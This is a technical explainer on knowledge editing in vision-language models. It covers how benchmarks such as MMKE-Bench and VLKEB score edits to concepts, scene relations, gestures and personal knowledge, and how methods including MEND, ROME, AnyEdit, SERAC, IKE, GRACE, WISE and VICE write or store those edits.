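# Editing visual concepts, relations, actions and personal knowledge in vision-language models

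## What is being edited when the knowledge is not a fact about one entity?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Some of the knowledge it acquires in its long and costly training is wrong from the start or goes out of date later. Knowledge editing means changing one chosen piece of that knowledge without repeating the training or altering the rest. The technique comes from text-only language models, where the piece was nearly always a fact about one named thing, such as the club a footballer plays for. A model that works with images may also need other kinds of knowledge, such as what a type of instrument looks like, what a hand signal means, or which mug in a photograph belongs to the person asking.

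*MMKE-Bench* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test edits for vision-language models, includes an edit to the offside signal in football. It stores each piece of knowledge as a pair, k = (i, d), where i is an image and d is a description in ordinary prose. For offside, the image shows an assistant referee signalling with a flag that an attacker is offside. The description covers both the movement and its consequence, a free kick to the other side from the place of the offence. The edit replaces the image with one of the signal for a substitution, changes the description of the movement to match, and moves the free kick to the penalty spot.

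The result is deliberately false, which makes this a counterfactual edit. No model could have learned this version of the rules in training, so a model that gives the new answers must have got them from the edit. If the edit works, a model shown an assistant referee making what used to be the substitution signal will answer that play restarts from the penalty spot. It should give the same answer for a different referee in a different stadium, and when the question about offside comes without a picture.

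### What a triple can hold

Most earlier work edits something much smaller. An entity edit concerns one named thing, and researchers usually write it as a triple of subject, relation and object: (Messi, club, Paris Saint-Germain) becomes (Messi, club, Inter Miami). With pictures there has to be one more link, from the image to the name. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write that link as a pair (i, e) of image and entity, and join it to the triple when the entity in the picture is also the subject of the fact:

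$$(i,e)\times_{e=s}(s,r,o)=(i,r,o)$$

In words, if this picture shows Messi and Messi plays for Inter Miami, then the man in this picture plays for Inter Miami. Separating recognition from factual knowledge distinguishes two errors: a model can mistake Messi for Mac Allister, or it can recognise Messi and misremember his club. A test that checks only the final answer can confuse the two. If a model mistakes a photograph of Messi for Mac Allister and therefore answers "Liverpool", an edit that adds the falsehood that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami will correct the final answer without fixing the recognition error.

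Part of the offside edit can be written as a triple, by changing the object in (offside, free kick taken from, place of the offence). The signal's appearance is harder to represent. In an entity edit, the picture only has to identify an individual, and every photograph of Messi identifies the same man. Two photographs show the same signal because of how the arms and flag are placed, whoever the referee is and wherever the camera stands, and a triple can only name that arrangement. A list of triples also doesn't record that the new picture, the new wording and the new restart belong to a single change. Du and colleagues chose free text because triples handle gestures, actions and relations between objects poorly. They are right about appearance, but they may overstate the case a little for the rule itself, since a good deal of football's laws could, with patience, be written as triples.

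### The parts of the model

*MIKE* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design of a vision-language model, which has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers that summarise what is in it. A connector converts those lists into inputs that a language model can process. The language model uses these inputs and the user's question to write the answer. In LLaVA-1.5, which appears in many editing experiments, the encoder comes from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The connector is a small network of a few layers, and the language model is Vicuna, with 7 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that store a trained model's knowledge. BLIP-2, another common test model, has a more elaborate connector, the Q-Former, which uses learned queries to extract information from the encoder. Both models are small and old by the standards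 of late 2026.

A wrong answer can start in any of the three parts. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that answers "ladder" when the object in the picture is a barrier. The answer alone doesn't show whether the encoder failed to separate the two shapes or the language model attached the wrong word to a good summary of the image. Facts about entities are often simpler. The language model can get Messi's club right or wrong without a picture, and Zhang and colleagues edit such facts with a plain black image in place of the photograph. A black image would not work for the whole of the offside edit, because half of that edit is about what the signal looks like.

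The main reason to edit a model is that retraining it on corrected data is expensive. Fine-tuning, which continues the training for a short while on the few facts that need to change, is cheaper, but Cheng and colleagues point out that the model may fit those few examples too closely and may forget other things. Editing methods try to avoid both problems. Some change the weights in a controlled way, some store the edits separately and decide for each question whether one applies, and some put the new knowledge in the prompt.

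### Four kinds of knowledge

A visual concept, such as the nadaswaram (a long double-reed wind instrument from South India), is a category with many different-looking members. A model has to recognise old and new nadaswarams, held by different players, seen from the side or half hidden by a microphone. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of cultural concepts called CulturalBind, reports that models recognise concepts poorly in pictures even when they can describe them in text. Its edits correct these failures, so the knowledge they add is true.

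That choice avoids a problem with counterfactual edits of concepts. If a model is edited to treat nadaswarams as oboes, it is unclear what the model should then call an oboe. The offside edit has the same problem, because it reassigns the substitution signal to offside without specifying what a substitution should then look like.

Some benchmarks count concepts as entities. The entities in MMKE-Bench include dog breeds, mushrooms, aircraft models and the sea bunny, a species of sea slug. Only about 28% of the entities in MIKE are people, and the rest include animals, plants and food. A published score for entity editing may therefore average over both named individuals and whole categories.

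The word "relation" has two meanings in this literature. One is a relation in a database, such as profession or club. When a model answers "What is this man's profession?", it uses the picture to identify the man and recalls his profession from memory. The 37 relations in MC-MKE are of this kind; Zhang and colleagues took them from an existing collection of text-only facts. The other meaning is a relation between things in the scene, such as a woman holding an umbrella rather than standing next to one. This can be written as (woman, holding, umbrella), just like an entity triple, but it is true only of that picture. Editing it means changing which arrangements of hand and object the model recognizes as holding. The relationship images in MMKE-Bench, which come from a dataset of people interacting with objects, show relations of this second kind.

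*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks for treating the entire image as a single entity. This does little harm with a portrait, but it leaves out scene relations, such as which of two people is holding an umbrella.

The offside signal is an example of knowledge about actions and rules. The model has to see what somebody is doing and, in many cases, know what follows from it. The rule matters more in some cases than in others. A picture of a person chopping wood involves hardly any rule, while a traffic officer's raised palm matters almost entirely because of the rule attached to it. Du and colleagues group actions and rules under visual semantic editing, together with facial emotions, the body language of cats and dogs, road signs, textures and styles of painting. An average over that group therefore mixes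 edits that are mainly about appearance with edits that are mainly about meaning.

The remaining kind of knowledge is user-specific, which covers facts about one person's possessions, people, pets and habits. An example from MMKE-Bench is a toy puppet and its place in its owner's habits. A general model could not have learned this beforehand, so there is no old answer to overwrite and no need for a counterfactual. Du and colleagues therefore speak of inserting knowledge. The edit should also apply more narrowly than a concept edit, covering this puppet from any angle but not an identical one in a shop window.

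### How researchers score an edit

The scope of an edit is the set of images and questions to which it should apply. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an edit about the number of skyscrapers in a picture. The edit should apply to a reworded question about the number, but it should not change the answer to a question about a publication date.

Reliability is how often the edited model gives the new answer on the very image and question used for the edit. Write M′ for the edited model, i for the image, q for the question and a for the new answer:

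$$\text{Reliability}=\mathbb{E}_{(i,q,a)}\;\mathbb{1}\left[M'(i,q)=a\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 is an indicator function, equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. 𝔼 is the average over all the edits in the test. If 80 edits out of 100 produce the new answer, reliability is 80%. Many experiments, including those of Du and colleagues, count correct tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole answers, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit.

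Image generality keeps the question and the answer and changes the picture to a different image i′ of the same thing:

$$\text{Image generality}=\mathbb{E}_{(i',q,a)}\;\mathbb{1}\left[M'(i',q)=a\right]$$

For an entity edit, i′ is another photograph of Messi. For the offside edit, it is another picture of the same signal. Benchmarks differ in how they obtain this second picture. Cheng and colleagues had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, draw it from a caption of the first. Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *KEBench*, now better known as VLKEB, objected that pictures made this way can drift from the content of the original, and used real photographs. Benchmarks also differ in which answer they use for comparison. In Cheng and colleagues' formula, the answer on the new picture has to match the edited model's answer on the old picture, whether or not that answer is the intended one.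 An edit that fails completely, and leaves the model giving the same old answer to both pictures, would get a perfect score for generality. The later benchmarks compare with the intended answer.

Text generality is the language counterpart, in which the question is reworded and the picture stays the same. Du and colleagues leave it out because they consider it unsuited to knowledge written as free text.

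Locality is how often a model's answers to unrelated questions stay the same after an edit, so an unchanged wrong answer counts as a success. Researchers measure it separately for questions with and without pictures. For the gesture edits in MMKE-Bench, the text questions come from Natural Questions, a general set of search-engine queries, and the picture questions come from VLKEB, which covers entities. A model could score perfectly on both and still have lost the signal for a corner kick, the kind of damage one would check for first.

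Portability measures whether the model can use the new knowledge to answer a related question that needs a further step. Huang and colleagues edit a model to identify the man in a picture of Messi as Cristiano Ronaldo, then ask where the man lives. The answer should now be Saudi Arabia. Zhang and colleagues use a closely related criterion, consistency, which requires that correcting the name of the person in a picture also changes the model's answer about that person's club.

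For other kinds of knowledge, portability questions can test something quite different. If an MMKE-Bench edit changes the designer of the Eiffel Tower, the portability question is what year the designer was born, with no picture given. To answer it, the model must recall a second fact. For the offside signal, Du and colleagues show two assistant referees in one image, one signalling offside and the other a corner, and ask for the colour of the top worn by the one signalling offside. The model must find the right referee and identify a colour, but it does not need the new restart rule. A lower portability score for gestures than for entities is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that knowledge about gestures is harder to apply.

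All of these scores also depend on how many edits the model has been through. In single editing, researchers apply one edit to the original model, run the tests, and restore the original before the next edit. In sequential editing, they apply edits one after another to the same model and test whether an early edit still holds after several later ones. Huang and colleagues consider this closer to real use, since the world keeps changing. It is also a much harder test. In their experiments, MEND, which trains an auxiliary network to compute the weight change for each edit, made MiniGPT-4 break down after around 14 edits, with outputs that were no longer valid numbers.

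### From MMEdit to harder tests

The first benchmark for editing vision-language models was MMEdit, which Cheng and colleagues published in 2023. They collected questions and captions for everyday photographs on which BLIP-2 had done badly, and most of the edits were short corrected answers. Li and colleagues found this too coarse, since a caption about a white-haired man arriving at a building is of little use to a reader who needs to know that he is the president. Their MIKE (2024) has 1,103 specific entities with at least five images each, and tests generality on another photograph of the same entity. VLKEB, from the same year, took its entities from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and added a test of portability. Simple methods soon did extremely well on the basic criteria. Fine-tuning the language model inside LLaVA-1.5 reached 99.59% reliability on VLKEB, and Du and colleagues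 cite this figure and 95.48% for image generality as a reason to build a harder benchmark. Huang and colleagues' own table gives an even higher image generality for LLaVA, 99.31%. But portability on VLKEB remained far from solved. The same fine-tuned LLaVA scored 30.23%, while unedited models averaged 36.80%, because the wording of a question is often enough to get part of the answer right.

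## How do parameter updates write such knowledge into a model?

A parameter update changes some of a model's weights so that a given input produces a new answer. For the offside edit, the method starts with one picture, one question and the new description, and must find weights that make the model produce that description. The model should also give the new description for other pictures of the signal, and its other behavior should change as little as possible.

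### Fine-tuning one part of the model

Fine-tuning is ordinary training on the edit alone. The training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gives the new answer a low probability. It then computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Researchers usually change only one part of the model. Cheng and colleagues tried two parts of BLIP-2, the last layer of its language model and its connector, the Q-Former.

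Fine-tuning the last layer and fine-tuning the connector were about equally reliable on question answering, producing the whole new answer for 57.66% and 60.56% of edits, respectively. Their side effects differed more. After the last layer was fine-tuned, BLIP-2 kept only 21.67% of its answers to unrelated text questions and 3.06% of its answers about unrelated pictures, because every answer passes through that layer. Fine-tuning the connector left all the text answers unchanged, because a question without a picture never reaches the connector, but BLIP-2 kept only 8.47% of its answers about unrelated pictures.

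Cheng and colleagues found the vision side harder to edit than the language side, although the connector may seem the natural place for an edit about appearance. MEND reached 99.4% reliability on BLIP-2's language model but 65.2% on its vision module. They suggest that a change to the last language layer acts directly on the output, while a change to the vision side only alters the language model's input. That can't be the whole explanation, since plain fine-tuning did slightly better on the connector than on the last language layer.

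These scores are also a poor guide to what fine-tuning can do. MiniGPT-4 with a fine-tuned last layer got 70.08% of tokens right but only 0.10% of whole answers, whereas the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 was almost perfectly reliable on VLKEB. The models and benchmarks differ, but training settings probably explain part of such a large gap.

### Networks that compute the edit

Fine-tuning on one example lowers the loss on that example, and nothing in the procedure controls what happens elsewhere. A hypernetwork editor adds that control by training a second network, on many practice edits, to compute the weight change. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced an early version, KnowledgeEditor or KE. Its network reads the question, the old answer and the new answer, and uses them to adjust the fine-tuning gradient. For a weight matrix W, the change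 is

$$\Delta W=\sigma(\eta)\,\bigl(\hat\alpha\odot\nabla_W L+\hat\beta\bigr)$$

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, α̂ rescales it entry by entry, and β̂ adds an offset. The factor σ(η) lies between 0 and 1 and can shrink the whole change to almost nothing. De Cao and colleagues train the network so that the edited model gives the new answer to the question and its paraphrases, while its predictions on other questions stay within a set margin of the original ones. Earlier work had instead limited how far the weights could move, but De Cao and colleagues argued that even a tiny change in the weights can alter many answers.

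MEND, by Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, also transforms the gradient, and its main contribution is a way to do this cheaply. A large model may have matrices with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, so the gradient for one matrix has 100 million entries. Even a simple linear network that took all of them as input would need about 2 trillion weights of its own. For a single token, however, the gradient always has the form

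$$\nabla_W L=\delta u^{\top}$$

where u is the input to the layer and δ records how the loss would change with each of the layer's outputs. A column of numbers times a row of numbers gives the full matrix, so 20,000 numbers contain everything in the 100 million. Such a matrix has rank one. For a longer text the gradient is a sum of these products, one for each token, and MEND processes them one at a time. A small network turns u and δ into new vectors ũ and δ̃, and the edited matrix is

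$$\tilde W=W-\alpha\,\tilde\delta\tilde u^{\top}$$

with a learned step size α. At the start of training the small network returns its input unchanged, so MEND begins as an ordinary fine-tuning step and gradually learns to improve on it.

MEND's training loss has two parts. The first is low when the edited model correctly answers an equivalent question, such as "Who is the UK PM?" after an edit made with "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". The second is low when the model's predictions on a random unrelated question stay the same. MEND therefore learns from examples how far an edit should spread, which makes the choice of training examples important for vision-language models. If the examples include reworded questions but no other photographs of the same gesture, nothing in the loss favours image generality.

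MEND works well on the basic criteria. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on BLIP-2, it produced the whole new answer for 98.51% of edits and preserved 96.65% of the answers about unrelated pictures, compared with 85.28% and 52.48% for KE. It is also fast: *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports that MEND made 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a text model with 6 billion weights, in about 98 seconds. That excludes the time to train the editor, which Mitchell and colleagues say is less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion weights.

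### The least-squares update

ROME needs no practice edits, and it took about 12 hours for the same 10,000 edits. The method, introduced by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treats one matrix in the language model, W, as a memory. At every layer, the model has a hidden state for each token, a list of numbers that summarises the text up to that point. A small two-stage network in the layer, called an MLP, turns this state into a vector k, the key. It then multiplies the key by W to get a second vector, the value, which later layers use. ROME edits a fact by changing W so that it returns a different value for that fact's key.

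Meng and colleagues chose the location by experiment. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer produced the right answer, and then restored one hidden state at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. The most effective states, apart from those just before the answer, were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. ROME takes its key from that position, averaged over several random texts placed before the subject. It then uses gradient descent to find a value, z, that makes the new answer likely without changing the model's predictions about what kind of thing the subject is.

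What remains is to change W so that it returns z for the key k. Many matrices would do, and the best choice is one close to the original matrix, W′. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *M2Edit*, write the problem with a penalty on the size of the change, and for a single edit it is

$$\min_W\;|Wk-z|^2+\lambda|W-W'|^2$$

The number λ sets how heavily a change counts against the solution. Write D for the change W − W′, and r for the gap z − W′k between the value wanted and the value the old matrix gives. The quantity to minimise becomes |Dk − r|² + λ|D|². Setting its derivative with respect to D to zero gives

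$$(Dk-r)k^{\top}+\lambda D=0$$

so D must be some column of numbers times kᵀ. Trying D = c r kᵀ, with c an unknown number, gives c(|k|² + λ) = 1, and therefore

$$W=W'+\frac{(z-W'k)\,k^{\top}}{\lambda+|k|^2}$$

This is a rank-one change, like MEND's for a single token, but here a formula replaces the trained network.

### How far one edit spreads

The same formula gives the effect on any other input. If a different picture or question produces the key k′, the output of the edited matrix shifts by

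$$(W-W')k'=(z-W'k)\,\frac{k\cdot k'}{\lambda+|k|^2}$$

Every input receives some multiple of the same correction, z − W′k, depending on how closely its key points in the same direction as k, the key used for the edit. If all keys have length 1 and λ is close to 0, the picture used for the edit receives almost the full correction. A new image whose key has a similarity of 0.9 to k receives about 90% of it, and one with a similarity of 0.4 receives about 40%. Adjusting λ can't change these proportions, because it scales every shift by the same factor. With λ = 1, the three amounts become 50%, 45% and 20%.

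For the offside edit, a second picture of the signal, taken from behind the goal in heavy rain, might have a similarity of 0.4. A picture of the original assistant referee signalling a corner a minute later, in the same light, might have a similarity of 0.9. The update would then shift the model's output for the corner more than twice as far as its output for the other offside picture, so image generality and locality could both suffer. A picture's meaning affects the update only to the extent that the key already reflects it.

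This calculation illustrates one linear layer, using invented similarities. In a real model, many more layers follow before the model picks one token, so a 40% shift might be enough to produce the new answer, or a 90% shift might fall short.

ROME itself uses a refined version of the formula. It requires W to return exactly z, and it measures similarity with a matrix C, estimated from the keys that Wikipedia text produces. The fraction of the correction that reaches k′ is then

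$$\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}k'}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

Dividing by C gives less weight to directions that are common among ordinary keys, so two inputs must share something more distinctive to count as similar. This helped a good deal in Meng and colleagues' tests. When they edited GPT-2 XL to give medicine as Pierre Curie's field, KE and MEND also changed the field of Robert Millikan, another physicist, to medicine, but ROME did not. Across tests of 7,500 false facts, the unedited model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one for 78.1% of questions about similar subjects. The figure was 75.4% after ROME, 40.4% after fine-tuning and 37.9% after MEND.

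Tian, He and colleagues (2026), in *AnyEdit++*, prove a related result for several pieces of text written into one matrix together. The interference between two pieces has an upper bound that grows with a weighted product of their keys, similar to the one in ROME's formula. Tian and colleagues want that product to be small so that one piece doesn't overwrite another. But for an edit to carry over to a new photograph, the product between the keys of two pictures of the same thing must be large.

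Applying ROME to gestures also raises the problem of where to take the key. When Deng, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Everything is Editable*, moved it from the last token of the subject's name to the last token of the question, ROME's success on a set of text-only facts fell from 77.9% to 44.1%, and on reworded questions from 68.4% to 23.6%. A question such as "What does this signal mean?" doesn't name the signal, and only the picture distinguishes offside from a corner, so the position where ROME works best is missing. Zhou and colleagues changed only the sixth layer of the language model when they tested ROME on vision-language models. Their own method, MLE, applies least-squares edits to the encoder and connector as well as the language model.

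### Writing a description instead of a word

ROME changes the hidden state at a single token, and that change has to steer everything the model writes afterwards. This is manageable for a short answer such as "Inter Miami", but a description of the offside signal and its restart rule has dozens of tokens, and each has to be correct given the ones before it. If every token has a 99% chance of being correct, a hundred-token description is correct word for word only about 37% of the time.

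*AnyEdit* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two further difficulties. The unedited model may assign the new text a very low probability, as often happens with code or mathematics, so the edit has to make a large change. The influence of one altered hidden state also fades as the answer gets longer. The paper's experiments included MEMIT, a successor to ROME that writes many facts at once, and AlphaEdit, which adds protection for existing knowledge. Both got much worse once the target passed 30 tokens, or about one long sentence.

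Deng and colleagues' method, UnKE, still changes one hidden state but updates more weights to produce it. It first searches for a change to the state of the question's last token at layer 7 that makes the remaining layers write the whole target text. It then adjusts all the weights of layer 7, including those of the attention module, which moves information between tokens, until the layer produces the new state by itself. No formula gives these weights, so UnKE finds them by gradient descent. Its loss also penalises changes to the states of the question's other tokens and to the states that ordinary text produces.

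Removing the penalty on the question's other tokens reduced the semantic similarity between output and target from 99.61 to 21.19. Removing the penalty on ordinary text improved UnKE's results on reworded questions, raising its ROUGE-L score from 77.70 to 83.20. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording of two texts matches in the same order, with 100 for a perfect match. Protecting old knowledge seems to have made the edit carry over less well to reworded questions.

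AnyEdit divides the target into chunks, of 40 tokens each for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the first chunk, it finds a change to the hidden state at the end of the question that makes the model write that chunk. For the second, it gives the model the question and the first chunk, and changes the state at the end of the first chunk. It repeats this until it has a key and a new value for every chunk, then fits them all with one least-squares update. Each changed state therefore has to steer at most 40 tokens. A variant uses gradient descent on a whole layer, as UnKE does. Adding chunking to existing methods made editing about 25% slower on average.

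Tian and colleagues object that fixed-length chunks can cut a function or an argument in half, so their version starts a new chunk wherever the model assigns the next token an especially low probability. In a vision-language model, the first chunk would matter most for image generality, because a new photograph would have to trigger the change at the end of the question before the model could generate the rest of the description.

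All these methods for long targets edit text-only models, and the main test is UnKEBench, Deng and colleagues' set of 1,000 false passages. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025) ran the methods on UnKEBench under the same conditions and added a test of locality. The table gives their ROUGE-L scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two columns compare the output with the target text, and the third measures locality by comparing answers to unrelated prompts before and after the edit.

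| Method | Original question | Reworded question | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 23.67 | 23.52 | 100.00 |
| ROME | 45.22 | 42.36 | 47.90 |
| MEMIT | 29.83 | 28.53 | 60.38 |
| UnKE | 93.32 | 79.28 | 53.90 |
| AnyEdit | 99.48 | 77.62 | 60.24 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-UKE) | 99.97 | 97.07 | 50.04 |

UnKE and AnyEdit solve the problem of length, but reworded questions are harder. On a second set of passages, from the AKEW benchmark, AnyEdit scored 99.99 on the original questions but 43.33 on reworded ones. An edited model may also reproduce a passage without being able to use it. When Deng and colleagues split each passage into smaller questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat edited with UnKE scored 42.49 out of 100 for factual correctness, although its ROUGE-L score on the original questions was 98.73.

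The fine-tuning result in the last row of the table is the most surprising, because earlier papers had reported that fine-tuning failed badly on long texts, with ROUGE-L scores of around 10. Xiong and colleagues attribute those failures to poor settings. The usual baseline computed its loss only on the final token of the target, so the model got almost no training signal from the rest of a long passage. They varied the scope of the loss, the layers and components to train, and the use of the model's chat format. The best combination beat both specialised methods on reworded questions, with a score of 65.51 on AKEW. It changed more unrelated answers than AnyEdit on UnKEBench, but fewer on AKEW. The same kind of baseline appears throughout the work on vision-language models, so a method's lead over fine-tuning there is weak evidence that the method is better unless the fine-tuning was set up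 well.

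## How do memory-based and in-context editors work?

A memory-based editor stores each edit outside the model's original weights and checks whether it applies to each query. An in-context editor puts the edit in the prompt and relies on the model to apply it only when relevant. With a parameter update, by contrast, how far an edit spreads is a side effect of the new weights.

### A list of edits and a second model

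Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, built SERAC for text-only models. It has three parts: a list of edits, a scope classifier, and a small second language model called the counterfactual model. SERAC makes an edit by adding it to the list, without training anything. When a query arrives, the classifier compares it with every stored edit and estimates the probability that each one applies. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise the counterfactual model answers instead, using the query and the edit with the highest probability.

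The classifier and the counterfactual model learn their tasks beforehand from practice edits. After an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister, the question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" should count as in scope, although its answer differs from the one in the edit. On a test with difficult questions of this kind, deciding whether an edit applied was harder than applying it. The classifier recognised only 85.5% of the questions as in scope, while the counterfactual model answered 98.7% correctly.

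SERAC stores each edit as a separate entry of about 3 kilobytes, so edits can't overwrite one another, and 75 simultaneous edits hardly lowered its scores. Images are harder to handle. When Li and colleagues tested SERAC on MIKE, it reached 100% image generality on one recognition task but did poorly on image locality. They suspect the classifier accepted images it should have rejected.

The original classifier takes only text as input, so it can't distinguish between pictures of different signals when the question about each is "What does this signal mean?" *Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* replaces it, in a method called MSCKE, with a classifier that encodes both the picture and the question with CLIP. The new classifier uses the question to pick out the relevant parts of the picture, then compares the result with each stored edit, using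 the same cut-off of 0.5. This also helps when two questions are about the same picture, since an edit about a kite shouldn't change an answer about the person flying it.

### Worked examples in the prompt

IKE (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*) puts the new fact in the prompt, after up to 32 demonstrations of how to treat a new fact, and uses no second model. Each demonstration gives some other invented fact, a question, and the answer the model should give. For example, one invented fact is that the composer Sylvano Bussotti plays jazz. A copy demonstration repeats this fact in the same words, an update demonstration rephrases it and still ends with jazz, and a retain demonstration asks about the violinist Fritz Kreisler and keeps the original answer. IKE uses the three types in the ratio 1:3:4, and a sentence encoder picks the examples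 closest to the new fact from a training set.

Zheng and colleagues removed one type at a time in tests on GPT-J. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer for reworded questions, and how often it kept its old answers for questions about similar subjects.

| Prompt | New answer, reworded questions (%) | Old answer, similar subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New fact alone | 91.0 | 37.9 |
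| All three types | 95.2 | 77.0 |
| Without copy | 96.9 | 73.9 |
| Without update | 73.8 | 83.4 |
| Without retain | 99.8 | 11.5 |
| Random choice of examples | 95.8 | 45.0 |

Without retain demonstrations, the model did worse on similar subjects than with no demonstrations. Copy and update examples always end with the new answer, so a prompt with only these examples leads the model to give that answer every time. Retain examples show the model where an edit stops applying, and their choice matters a good deal. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a case in which IKE failed even on the original question, probably because its retain examples were about languages and the edit was about a location. The paper's method trains a retriever to choose retain examples for each edit. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge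 Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still defines the prompt by copy, update and retain examples.

A prompt has limited room, so IKE can't include thousands of edits at once. Zheng and colleagues suggested keeping the edits in an external store and retrieving only the relevant one, which again requires something like SERAC's classifier.

### Edits stored inside a layer

GRACE works on the model's hidden states. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach a codebook to one layer of the model. To make an edit, GRACE runs the question through the model and saves the hidden state that reaches this layer as a key. It then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to find a value v, a replacement output that leads the later layers to the new answer. Each key also has a radius ε. For a new query with hidden state h, GRACE finds the nearest key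 k and computes

$$\text{output}=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } d(h,k)<\varepsilon\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where d is the distance between the two states and f is the original layer. In models that generate text, the replacement happens only at the last token of the prompt.

If a later edit falls close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE enlarges that key's radius instead of adding a new entry. If the answer is different, it adds a key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two, so the regions don't overlap. A thousand question-answering edits to a small T5 model needed only 137 keys. But when Hartvigsen and colleagues replaced 1,392 sentences in biographies, GRACE needed 1,341 keys, because nearly every target sentence was different. Descriptions of gestures would probably also need a key each, and each key would keep its starting radius. The developer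 chooses one starting radius for all edits. A larger one makes edits more general but affects more unrelated queries.

In practice GRACE's regions are often too small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, made 1,000 edits to Llama-2-7B with it, and the edited model scored 0.93 on the original questions but 0.08 on reworded ones. Their own method, WISE, copies one matrix of a later layer and trains the copy on the edits, while the original stays as it was. It is a mixed case, since the edits are weight changes but a router decides when to use them. For a query x, the router computes

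$$\Delta(x)=\left|a(x)\,(W_{\text{copy}}-W_{\text{orig}})\right|$$

where a(x) is the vector that enters the matrix. This is how far the edited copy would shift the layer's output for that query, the same kind of shift that the least-squares formula gave for ROME. ROME always applies it, but WISE uses the copy only if the shift exceeds a threshold, and otherwise uses the original matrix. Its training makes the shift large for edits and small for unrelated text.

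After 1,000 edits, WISE scored 0.77 on the original questions, 0.72 on reworded ones and 1.00 on locality. WISE's threshold is the smallest shift that any stored edit produces, so one weak edit makes it easier for every query to trigger the copy.

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing for Vision Language Models with Low-Rank Mixture-of-Experts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes LiveEdit, which was designed for long series of edits to vision-language models. For each edit, a trained generator takes the hidden states for the picture, question and answer and produces two small matrices, U and V, which together form the edit's expert. LiveEdit stores the expert with two summaries, one of the parts of the picture that matter to the question and one of the question itself.

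A query then passes through two stages. LiveEdit first compares the query's picture with each stored picture, and keeps an expert only if its picture is more similar to the query's than a learned reference, the sentinel, is. Several experts may survive, since one photograph can have edits on different subjects. In the second stage, LiveEdit weights them by the similarity s between the query's wording and the wording of each edit, and adds their outputs to the hidden state h:

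$$\hat h=h+\sum_e w_e\,\mathrm{ReLU}(hU_e^{\top})V_e,\qquad w_e=\sigma(s_e)\,\frac{e^{s_e}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The fraction compares the surviving experts with one another, and σ(s), which lies between 0 and 1, measures how well each fits on its own. If two experts survive with similarities of 3 and −1, their weights are about 0.94 and 0.005. If only the second survives, the fraction alone would give it a weight of 1, but σ reduces this to 0.27 because the match is poor.

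### VICE

VICE combines IKE's demonstrations with a store of edits and a component trained to decide whether an edit applies to a query. Wang, Wu and colleagues designed it after finding that edited models' answers about birds could change with the background of the picture (*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, 2026).

When an edit arrives, VICE first has the unedited vision-language model summarize the picture without answering the question. The summary has three lines: the visual evidence that matters to the question, other things in the picture that might distract from it, and a contrast between the two. In a good summary for the offside edit, the evidence might be that the assistant referee is holding the flag level above his head with both hands. The distractors would be the floodlights and advertising boards, and the contrast would be that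 only the arms and flag bear on the meaning of the signal.

VICE then retrieves demonstrations from a training set by sentence similarity, as IKE does. It expands IKE's three types of demonstration to five, because a demonstration can now vary either the question or the picture. Each demonstration is built around its own example edit.

| Role | Picture summarised | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
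| Copy | The example edit's picture | The same question | New |
| Text-update | The example edit's picture | A reworded question | New |
| Image-update | A different picture of the same thing | The same question | New |
| Text-retain | The example edit's picture | An unrelated text question | Old |
| Image-retain | An unrelated picture | A question about that picture | Old |

VICE stores the edit, its summary and its demonstrations together. It does not change the model's weights. It provides the demonstrations only as text, so the only image the model receives is the one in the user's query.

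To answer a query, VICE encodes the picture and the question with CLIP and passes the result through a small trained network, the scope head, which turns it into 256 numbers. It does the same for each stored edit and finds the one most similar to the query. If the similarity is at least 0.65, the frozen model receives the demonstrations, the summary, the new fact and the query. Otherwise, it receives only the query.

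The scope head learns from practice edits before any real editing starts. One part of its loss pulls reworded questions and second pictures towards the edit they belong to and away from other edits. The other part penalises an unrelated query whenever its similarity to any edit is above 0.5. Wang and colleagues train a separate head for each benchmark on that benchmark's training examples.

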